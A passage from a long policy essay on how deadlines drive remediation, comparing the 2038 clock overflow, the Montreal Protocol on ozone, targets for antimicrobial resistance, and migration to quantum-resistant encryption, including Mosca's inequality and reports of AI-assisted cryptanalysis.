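Owners have some good reasons to wait. The repair may become cheaper, as Y2K repairs did, and the owner may replace the system before 2038 anyway. Discounting alone does not explain doing nothing. If an owner discounts future losses by 5 percent a year, a loss of €1,000 eleven years from now counts as about €585 today, so a €300 repair is still worth making. For a computer that can install an update overnight, waiting does little harm as long as somebody remembers to do it. Fewer people responded to the survey when they had a month than when they had a week,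 which suggests that some will forget.

Equipment that nobody can update is different, because every new unit with a 32-bit clock adds to the number that someone will have to replace. To avoid this, a manufacturer has to stop selling such units one product lifetime before January 2038. If, for illustration, a phone lasts four years and a car lasts twenty, manufacturers could sell phones with 32-bit clocks until January 2034 but should have stopped selling cars with them by January 2018. Software that works with future dates also reaches the limit early. One FreeBSD user gave the example of a program that keeps backups for 15 years, which has needed dates past January 2038 since January 2023.

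The car manufacturer could have fixed the clock cheaply at the design stage, but whoever owns the car in 2038 will have to deal with the failure. By then the warranty will have expired and the engineers may have retired. Managers acted on Y2K partly because they expected to answer for their own systems within a few years. A distant deadline removes much of that pressure, even when nobody doubts the date.

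Governments could restore some of the pressure by adopting a deadline and requiring all long-lived equipment sold after it to handle dates beyond 2038. That would make today's manufacturers responsible while they can still change the design. Regulators would have to collect declarations and also test the equipment, which they could do by setting its clock forward.

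## Ozone depletion and antimicrobial resistance

The 2038 rollover has an exact date, but it has prompted little remediation outside the main operating systems. Ozone depletion and antimicrobial resistance have no failure date. Both result from millions of acts that each do almost no harm, such as refilling a refrigerator with coolant or taking an antibiotic for a sore throat. Governments have set dated targets for both. The targets for ozone largely worked, while those for resistance have so far changed much less.

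### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and as solvents, because these chemicals were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. One common kind, CFC-12, lasts more than a century in the air, so each year's emissions add to those of earlier years.

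For a decade, CFC damage to the ozone layer was a theory that nobody had seen borne out, and it led only to cheap measures. In 1977 the US Congress legislated to end the use of CFCs in aerosol sprays by 1978, and companies such as DuPont removed them from their sprays to protect their image. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes these as zero-cost moves, since a pump could replace the aerosol can. In 1980 the US environmental regulator proposed freezing the other uses of CFCs but did not follow through.

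In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. That May, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Models had predicted a slow loss of a few percent. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, on September 16, 1987, without waiting for proof that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Scientists firmly established that link only in March 1988.

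The ozone hole let people see what had been only a calculation, roughly as the clock tests did for Y2K. But the clock tests showed the failure in advance, whereas the hole was the damage itself. The hole was not a trigger, because nobody had agreed what to do if one appeared.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

After an initial freeze, the treaty required developed countries to cut their CFC consumption by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998, compared with 1986. Nothing in the atmosphere would have changed abruptly in 1998. Dugoua interprets the numbers as reflecting what industry thought it could achieve in a reasonable time if it invested in research. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

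The treaty also requires its members to reassess the cuts using reports from expert panels, starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that (*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2022). The panels have deadlines too. Under the 2026 timetable published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency and a sponsor of the assessments, journals had to have accepted every cited paper by June 1, a review meeting was scheduled in Geneva for July 20 to 24, and the full report was due on December 31. Because the reviews are scheduled in advance, governments don't have to argue about whether the evidence has changed enough to justify another meeting.

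The early reviews led to much tougher deadlines. The members moved the deadline for CFCs closer twice in five years, although the usual worry about an adopted deadline is that the people who set it will postpone it. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to the end of 1995. They also added more chemicals to the list. The legal procedure helped because a faster cut in a chemical already on the list requires only an adjustment, which binds every member and which a large majority can pass if consensus fails. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

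Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and the restrictions later covered products containing them, such as refrigerators. The treaty also included a threat to ban trade in products made using CFCs, even if they contained none, but members never imposed that ban. When few countries belong to such a treaty, the restrictions cost members about as much as outsiders. Once most large economies have joined, an outsider loses most of its suppliers and customers, and a factory gains little by moving abroad to escape the rules. In terms of Barrett's theory, the restrictions changed each country's preference from free-riding to joining if the others did. Every country has now ratified the original treaty.

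Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and could not easily afford the replacements, so in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Patents were one such cost, since their owners could charge for a substitute or refuse to license it. Developing countries feared the same would happen with the next generation of coolants, so IGSD (2014), a research institute, examined the fund's role in dealing with patents. Members agreed on nearly $1 billion for the fund in 2023, the most ever, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat announced.

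A separate panel advises on technology. Its committees each cover a group of uses, such as foams or medical products, and many of their members came from the companies that used CFCs. The committees reported which uses could switch, to what, and how soon. Their findings gave governments a more reliable basis for setting phase-out dates than a manufacturer's claims, and let engineers from competing firms learn which replacements worked.

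Exemptions made strict dates possible, because one difficult use could not hold up all the others. Manufacturers could use CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after they had to stop using them in refrigerators. Other exemptions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, meaning that factories use them up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exemption was based on an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the material would leak. According to the 2022 assessment, eliminating feedstock emissions would return chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to their 1980 level almost four years sooner. Ending the exemption for methyl bromide, a gas used to kill pests in shipped goods, would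 bring that date forward by another two years.

### Whether the treaty put engineers to work

Ozone depletion was a slow, diffuse risk, but unlike climate change and antimicrobial resistance, it led to an engineering effort like the one for Y2K. Engineers redesigned a great many products, which allowed world production and consumption of CFCs to fall by more than 80 percent within a decade of the Montreal Protocol.

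Some cuts in CFC use were easy. Factories could recycle CFCs or waste less, and in 1988 US regulators approved an existing chemical, HCFC-22, for the foam in fast-food packaging. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder. Chemists had known for decades about molecules that resembled CFCs in theory, but nobody had worked out which were safe to breathe, how they behaved under pressure, or how to adapt compressors and other installed equipment to them.

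To test whether the treaty caused this research, Dugoua listed 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She counted how often US patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. She compared the counts with those for a control group of industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone, and used software that sorts texts by topic to make the two groups more alike.

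The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group of interest. In a hypothetical example, if yearly patents on substitutes rose from 10 to 60 while patents on the control chemicals rose from 10 to 20, the method would attribute 40 of the 50 extra patents to the treaty, a 400 percent increase over the original 10.

Dugoua found the same increase for patents and a 500 percent increase for scientific articles. Both counts had been low and flat until 1987. The increases became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a delay of about as long as research takes to produce results. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a blend of control chemicals weighted to match their history before 1987, gave smaller increases of about 180 percent for articles and 135 percent for patents, so even the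 lowest estimate means that patenting more than doubled.

The smaller estimate is also plausible. A 1983 study estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. If companies expected a similar increase, each 1 percent rise in the expected price produced between 0.14 and 0.27 percent more patents, which is close to what other economists have found for the effect of energy prices on energy-saving inventions.

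The main rival explanation is that substitutes were already available and the treaty merely ratified a change that industry wanted. Dialogue Earth makes a version of this case. DuPont, which had a quarter of the world CFC market, had identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. By 1988 the head of its CFC division was talking about a billion-pound market for substitutes.

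Dugoua, though, found that patenting climbed gradually over several years, without the spike that would be expected if companies had been hiding finished inventions and rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable. The increase was about as large for molecules that never went into consumer products, so it did not depend on worried shoppers. These results are compatible with DuPont's early patent, because a company can know which molecule it would use and still have most of the work ahead of it. Before 1987, a company had little reason to pay for that work while its competitors went on selling cheap CFCs.

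The study provides less evidence about which part of the treaty mattered. The dated cuts and the trade restrictions were in the same document, and the proof about the ozone hole followed six months later, which must have made companies expect stricter rules. The control group may also be a weakness, because it consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which Congress singled out for regulation in 1990, and that could have changed how often inventors mentioned them. Still, the flat line before 1987 makes it hard to believe that the science alone would have been enough, since the theory was by then 13 years old and the hole had been public knowledge for two years.

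Barrett and other economists who model treaties had concluded that countries mostly sign agreements that cost them little. Dugoua accepts that the first cuts, agreed in 1987, looked cheap, but argues that this was only because people expected research to lower their cost. Once companies had done the research, deeper cuts also became cheaper, and governments could agree in 1990 and 1992 to measures they could not have agreed to in 1987. A modest but binding first deadline may therefore achieve more than its target.

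### The state of the ozone layer

Emissions began to fall in the late 1980s, but chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere started to decline only around 2000. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in most of the rest of the world. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the amount of these substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole.

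The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the treaty's progress. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone loss more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average. A year later, strong polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) quoted an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. If the treaty's members had judged their progress by the hole alone, they would have waited decades for a clear answer and had several false alarms. They were able to act sooner because they also tracked how much of these chemicals factories produced.

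Scientists can check countries' CFC reports against air samples. In the 2010s, the samples showed more CFC-11 than the reports could explain. Scientists traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell substantially after governments responded. Y2K officials had no comparable check on agencies' reports.

The monitoring has gaps, and interest in filling them is limited. At their November 2026 meeting, the ozone treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat had warned in July that it could be unable to operate by 2031 if too many members pay late or not at all. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reported research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s. Unlike Y2K repair work,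 which could stop in March 2000, the treaty needs attention for another four decades after most of the engineering is finished.

### How resistance builds up

A course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for any resistant ones, both in the infection and among the harmless bacteria in the patient's gut. Bacteria can then pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. When people use less of a drug, resistance to it may decline, but often slowly and incompletely, because many resistant strains grow almost as well as ordinary ones.

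Drugs therefore stop working one at a time, against one kind of infection at a time, and doctors switch to the next drug. Hospitals in one country may already have run out of effective drugs for an infection that is easy to treat in another.

Resistant bacteria also travel with people, animals and food, so a country that limits its antibiotic use bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose each unnecessary course of antibiotics does €20 of future harm, spread evenly across 20 countries, and preventing it costs €5 in doctors' time and testing. Prevention leaves the world €15 better off, but the country that pays for it avoids only €1 of harm. A doctor with a worried patient faces a similar problem, because the patient may benefit slightly from a prescription today while most of the harm falls on other people.

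The most thorough estimates of deaths from drug resistance come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. About 4.71 million people died in 2021 who would have survived without a resistant bacterial infection. About 1.14 million of them would have survived if the same infection had responded to drugs. By 2050, the project expects 8.22 million deaths a year by the first measure and 1.91 million by the second. An earlier, widely quoted British government review projected 10 million a year by then.

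The same project estimated that better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent about 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Many people die because they cannot get an antibiotic. A treaty that only cut global consumption, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, could cause deaths among the people it was meant to protect.

### Why new antibiotics earn so little

A company normally recovers the cost of a new drug by selling as much of it as possible. But good doctors save a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat, because every use gives bacteria another chance to adapt. Patients who do need it take it for days or weeks, not years, and it competes with old antibiotics that cost very little. Hospitals benefit from having the drug in reserve, but they pay for it only when they use it.

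The American company Achaogen won US approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. The drug worked against some highly resistant infections, but too few hospitals bought it. Large companies had mostly left antibiotic development by then. In 2025 the World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development, down from 97 two years earlier, and considered only 15 of them innovative.

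Governments can pay for research in advance, which reduces a company's costs but doesn't address the poor sales that follow. They can also promise to pay for results, which economists call a pull incentive. The UK has gone furthest with this. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed fee of about £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, for up to ten years. The companies receive the same amount however often doctors prescribe the drugs, so neither companies have a reason to promote them nor hospitals to overuse them. The government later made the scheme permanent and extended it to the rest of the UK.

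The first two drugs were already on the market, so the pilot could show that such contracts are workable but not that they produce new antibiotics. The UK is also a small customer. Kevin Outterson, a law professor who has studied these incentives, estimated in 2021 that a subscription would have to total roughly $3 billion worldwide over ten years to make developing a new antibiotic worthwhile. Ten years of the British fee is a few percent of that. Other countries can benefit from any new drugs that result without contributing, which is a good reason to want a larger buyer.

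The PASTEUR Act would have the US government sign subscription contracts worth between $750 million and $3 billion for each important new antimicrobial. Senators of both parties introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none of those bills became law. Because antimicrobial resistance has no known failure date, opponents can always argue that the bill can wait another year.

### Targets for resistance

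In 2015 the world's health ministers adopted a global action plan on antimicrobial resistance. It called for better public awareness, more surveillance, fewer infections, more careful use of drugs, and investment in new ones. Its clearest deadline was for each country to have a national plan within two years. By 2024, 178 countries had written one, but WHO reported that only about a tenth had given theirs a dedicated budget. The SEC's disclosure rules had a similarly superficial effect on what companies reported about Y2K.

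In September 2024, world leaders added a target for results in a United Nations declaration, undertaking to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. They also wanted at least 60 percent of countries to have funded their plans by then, with the help of $100 million from donors. An early draft included a 30 percent cut in antimicrobial use in farming, but the final text specified only a meaningful reduction. The declaration contains no penalty for missing these targets. The leaders also called for an independent scientific panel in 2025 and a revised global plan by 2026, which would give the effort some of the regular review that the ozone treaty has had since 1990.

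The death target is hard to monitor. A 10% reduction from the 2019 baseline of 4.95 million would mean 495,000 fewer deaths. The *Lancet* estimate for 2021 was already 240,000 below that baseline, almost half of the promised reduction, three years before the target was set. Revised methods and the unusual conditions of the pandemic probably account for much of that difference. When an update to a statistical model can produce this much apparent progress, the target puts little pressure on governments to act.

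Direct measurements of resistance are less ambiguous and not encouraging. In October 2025 WHO reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to the antibiotics used against them. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in more than 40 percent of the combinations of drug and bacterium that WHO tracks. Nearly half of all countries sent no data for 2023. Even so, the UK, which has the most developed scheme for buying new antibiotics, decided in 2025 to close the Fleming Fund as it reduced its aid budget. The fund had paid for laboratories and surveillance in parts of Africa and Asia, which would help show where new antibiotics are needed.

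### Why dated targets did more for ozone

| | Ozone depletion | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | Chemical companies and the industries they supplied | Doctors, farmers, pharmacists and patients everywhere |
| Best level of use | Close to zero | Enough to treat everyone who needs it |
| Substitutes | Known on paper by 1987 and developed soon after | Few, and bacteria adapt to those too |
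| Measure of progress | Production, checked against air samples | Estimated deaths, with no data from many countries |
| Penalty | Trade restrictions | None in the 2015 plan or the 2024 declaration |
| Money for poorer countries | A permanent fund | Donors' programs, some of them closing |

The two cases differ in six ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Several of the differences also depend on one another. For example, governments could measure CFCs easily because few companies made them, and they could hardly have threatened trade restrictions without a way to tell who was breaking the rules.

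The difference between substitutes for ozone-depleting products and new antibiotics may be underrated. An ozone rule that bans the old product creates customers for the new one, so DuPont could expect a billion-pound market. Rules for careful antibiotic use shrink the market for new antibiotics. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to help meet the ozone deadlines, but they need a separate incentive to develop antibiotics, such as the British subscription. Bacteria will also keep evolving, so new antibiotics will always be needed, whereas ozone chemistry stays the same after engineers find a substitute.

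Trade restrictions could also be used against antimicrobial resistance. In 2023 the European Union adopted rules that bar imports of meat and other animal products from September 2026 if farmers gave the animals antimicrobials to make them grow faster. The rules cover only one use of the drugs, but like the ozone restrictions, they make exporters bear part of the cost of not taking part.

Comparisons within each case are more informative than the comparison between them. The ozone treaty set deadlines for ending most uses of the chemicals but none for their use as feedstocks, which has been expanding rapidly. Demand for the products made from them explains some of that growth, but the growth is at least consistent with the view that the controls caused the reductions in other uses.

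Dated targets have also worked against parts of the resistance problem. The Dutch government told livestock farmers to halve their antibiotic use between 2009 and 2013, and sales fell by more than half. Vets and farmers had to record every prescription, so the authorities could see which farms used the most. In 2015, scientists in China reported that a gene for resistance to colistin, a drug of last resort for people, was spreading from pigs. The government banned colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed from 2017. Wang and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2020 that sales of the drug for animals fell by about 90 percent and that the share of pig samples of *E. coli* that were resistant to it fell from 34 to 5 percent within about two years.

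Neither country had a known failure date. Each had a single government with authority over the people concerned, a use of antibiotics that farmers could largely give up, and a quantity that officials could count. These conditions resemble those of the ozone treaty more than those of a worldwide promise to reduce deaths, which suggests that how narrow a target is matters at least as much as its date.

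## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Of the problems without a failure date, the quantum threat to encryption is the most like Y2K. Engineers know the repair and can often install it as a software update, but nobody knows when the old encryption will fail. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote that teams of engineers would need many years to find public-key cryptography wherever it exists and replace what is vulnerable with quantum-resistant successors. *What Y2K Can Teach Us About Q-Day*, an essay comparing the two efforts, attributes the lack of urgency mostly to the missing deadline, but the progress so far only partly supports that explanation.

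### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the owner of a key publishes the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. The product often has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the primes from a number that size.

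In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. To see how this works for 15, consider the powers of 2. Dividing 2, 4, 8 and 16 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1. Higher powers of 2 repeat the same four remainders, so the cycle has length four. Half that length is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a large quantum computer could find its length without listing them. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind of public-key cryptography.

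Computers use public-key cryptography for two jobs. Key exchange sets up the secret that encrypts a conversation, and digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a software update. An attacker can record an encrypted conversation today and decrypt it once a big enough quantum computer exists. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the NSA says it believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2035, however, cannot use them to break into a computer in 2026. Secrets therefore need protection sooner than most signatures do.

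### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations have to replace their encryption before large quantum computers exist, and earlier still if their data must stay secret for a long time. Michele Mosca's rule, which DigiCert, a seller of digital certificates, and many other companies now repeat to their customers, compares three periods. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until the machine exists. If

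x + y > z,

it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and expects a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 15. It will send the last records under the old encryption in year 8, and these must stay secret until year 18, three years after the computer arrives. Records sent before year 5 are safe because their secrecy period ends before year 15. The hospital can avoid any exposure by finishing the migration in five years, or by first moving the connections that carry patient records. If the records had to stay secret for 20 years, even an instant migration would not protect those that attackers had copied during the past five years.

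Nobody knows z, so it is better to give each year a probability. Suppose, for illustration, a hazard rate of 5 percent, meaning that if no such machine exists yet, one has a 5 percent chance of appearing in the next year. The chance that none has appeared after n years is 0.95ⁿ. For the hospital, x + y is 18, so the chance that some records will be exposed is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 percent. Finishing a year earlier lowers it to 58 percent. If exposure would cost the hospital €10 million, the earlier finish is worth about €200,000.

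An organization that plans for a single date misses much of this risk. With the same odds, the machine has an even chance of appearing within about 13.5 years. An organization that needs 5 years of secrecy and 8 years to migrate would compare its total of 13 years with 13.5 and conclude that it had just enough time, even though it has a 49 percent chance of being late.

According to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, Mosca also estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a 1 in 7 chance of breaking some fundamental public-key cryptography by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that no such computer exists yet. This is only weak evidence against Mosca's estimates, which gave a 6 in 7 chance that there would be none by 2026. If the 2015 figures were right, the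 chance of one by 2031 is now (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or 42 percent.

Owners can use Mosca's inequality to work out when to start without agreeing on a failure date. However, the answer differs for each owner, and few owners know y, the time their migration will take, before they have inventoried their encryption. The inequality also doesn't coordinate owners, although a connection is quantum-safe only if the computers at both ends support the new method.

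### Dates in place of the missing one

Governments set common dates instead. Mabey (2024), in *NIST's Urgent Call*, traces the American date to a May 2022 national security memorandum that set a 2035 target for federal systems. The aim was to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035", as quoted in *NIST's Roadmap*. Like the first cuts in the Montreal Protocol, the date seems to reflect what people thought they could manage rather than when the damage would begin.

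NIST turned the target into a schedule for each method. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft for public comment by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), proposed deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve keys of the lowest approved strength after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. According to Encryption Consulting, organizations may still use a deprecated method, with restrictions, but a disallowed one is no longer approved. Stronger keys would have gone straight from acceptable to disallowed in 2035. When Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public forum in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a reader named Mike Gardiner called this odd and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The final version deprecates keys of every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

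| Who set the date | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems use quantum-safe methods |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | The companies' own systems |
| United Kingdom | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | An inventory and plan, then the most important systems, then the rest |
| Google | 2029 | The company's own systems |
| US government | 2030 and 2031, then 2035 | The most sensitive federal systems, then the rest |
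| European Union | End of 2026, 2030 and 2035 | A start in every member state, then high-risk uses, then as many medium-risk ones as feasible |

The British and European dates come from plans published in 2025. These staged dates resemble OMB's interim targets for Y2K, and they let officials see well before 2035 whether an organization is late. They also put the inventory first, which shows how long the rest of the work will take.

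The NSA's date is the only one in the table that applies mainly to purchases. A supplier that misses it cannot sell new products for national security systems, so the date can be enforced without going to court. It also keeps agencies from buying more equipment that they will have to replace. A rule against selling long-lived products with 32-bit clocks would do the same for 2038. Because the government is such a large customer, manufacturers may sell the products that meet its requirement to everyone else too.

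At the other extreme, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, set a date that carries no penalty. In March 2022 it started a countdown to April 14, 2030, when it estimated that a quantum computer would be able to break present-day cybersecurity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2022). Bruno Huttner, who co-chairs the association's working group on the subject, was franker in *Cloud Security in the Quantum Era* (2022), calling it a "plausible date" that the group would use "as a flag". The day was presumably chosen because April 14 is World Quantum Day, which QuintessenceLabs' *World Quantum Day* (2026) explains as a reference to the first digits of Planck's constant, a basic number in quantum physics. Another countdown, from Cybersecurity Ventures' *Y2Q will be here sooner than you think*, ends on January 1, 2031.

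The countdown may have helped security managers explain the problem to their boards, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made anyone migrate sooner. In 2022 it showed eight years remaining, which some people could have taken as a reason to wait. If April 2030 passes without a quantum computer breaking encryption, sceptics will find it easy to mock the warnings, even though the arguments for migration never depended on that date.

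### Falling estimates and earlier dates

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption have fallen much faster than publicly known progress in quantum hardware would suggest. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors, so engineers need many physical qubits to make one reliable, or logical, qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under a million physical qubits running for less than a week.

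Most of the reduction came from a better algorithm and denser storage. The 2019 design needs about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli operations, the resource-intensive steps in such a calculation. The 2025 design needs more Toffolis, 6.5 billion, but only about 1,400 logical qubits. Both estimates assume the same hardware error rate and speed. The failure date therefore moved closer without anyone building a better qubit, and someone tracking only the size of laboratory machines would have missed the change.

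Gidney's paper nevertheless supported NIST's draft dates of 2030 and 2035. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but did not want security to depend on progress being slow. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the transition. Otto reported that it brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, but the change is probably narrower. The final version of the NIST report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), describes the order as directing agencies to prioritize their most sensitive systems. Coker gives 2031 as the deadline for those systems, and Encryption Consulting says that OMB kept 2035 for full migration.

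Other regulators have also kept setting earlier dates, according to Ivezic. As with the ozone treaty, the people who could have postponed an adopted deadline tightened it instead. Falling estimates are a likely reason, since they reduce z in Mosca's inequality without changing x or y. But the main evidence for this is that the deadlines moved after the estimates fell, and in 2026 officials also had to worry about AI getting much better at mathematics.

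The clearest case of new information changing a migration date did not involve quantum computers. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI discovered flaws in encryption methods now in use online. Both companies told the US government, according to Johnson. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had made such discoveries, and that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Three days later, Johnson reports, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were moving their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Both companies knew what the weaknesses were, and they changed their schedules within months of finding them.

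Everyone else had much less information. Eight technology companies, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), urged organizations to speed up their migration "as soon as possible" but gave no date. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had not named the affected methods, and that the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed from the wording of the NSA's advice that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might work as a stopgap, but nobody has confirmed this. Publishing the attack would help attackers before owners could finish their repairs, but secrecy leaves an owner with a thousand systems unable to tell which ones to repair first.

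### Replacements can fail too

The replacements rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are thought to find hard, and researchers can be wrong about that. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, as Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a 128-bit key, halving the strength cuts the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

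The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). They could withdraw it because nobody had deployed it. If manufacturers had already built HAWK permanently into cars or payment terminals, those devices would have needed a second replacement.

Four months later, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main new standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. The attack is not a practical danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of these standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. A much smaller quantum computer could break the older methods, so the group advised organizations to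 keep migrating. But it also thought other researchers would probably improve the attack soon, and wanted NIST to standardize more methods with different designs.

CIRG also advised building systems in which owners can quickly replace one algorithm with another, a property engineers call crypto-agility. Developers have their programs call a shared library, where a setting selects the algorithm, instead of writing a particular one into every program. This shortens the migration time, y in Mosca's inequality, which can help more than a better forecast when the failure date is unknown. If the hospital could migrate in two years instead of eight, x + y would fall from 18 to 12, and the hospital would be safe if a quantum computer arrived in 15 years. It would also be ready for a weakness that nobody had predicted, like HAWK's.

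When agility lets two computers choose among several methods, an attacker may be able to trick them into choosing the weakest, as researchers showed in 2015 with the protocol that secures websites. Owners therefore have to turn off old methods as well as add new ones. Agility also cannot protect conversations that attackers have already recorded. Using a hybrid from the start, which combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both, gives some protection against later decryption.

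### Progress by type of system

Web traffic has moved quickly to quantum-safe key exchange. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching it used the new method, up from about 2 percent at the start of 2024. Most of those users didn't have to do anything, because Google and a few other companies updated their browsers, Cloudflare updated its servers, and the new method became the default. The figure covers only the connection between the user and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use an older method.

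*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an October 2026 review by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, which found that quantum-safe key exchange was already shipping in products but quantum-safe signatures were lagging. This is partly because quantum-safe signatures are larger. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, a quantum-safe method, takes 2,420. Signatures also involve more parties, since the authorities that vouch for websites, the makers of the hardware that stores their keys, and every device that checks a signature all have to support the new method.

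Embedded devices are probably the furthest behind in replacing encryption, though there are no good public counts. In its December guidance, the NSA tells operators to identify equipment they cannot patch. Many of these devices will also need a fix before their clocks overflow in 2038.

This comparison is a reason to doubt that the missing date is the main cause of delay. Key exchange and signatures have the same unknown failure date and mostly the same adopted deadlines. Their progress differs partly because the danger from recorded traffic makes key exchange more urgent, and partly because of who has to do the work. A few browser makers and network companies could repair key exchange for billions of people, much as Debian's volunteers repaired the clock for everyone who installs Debian 13.

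### Critics of the threat and of the dates

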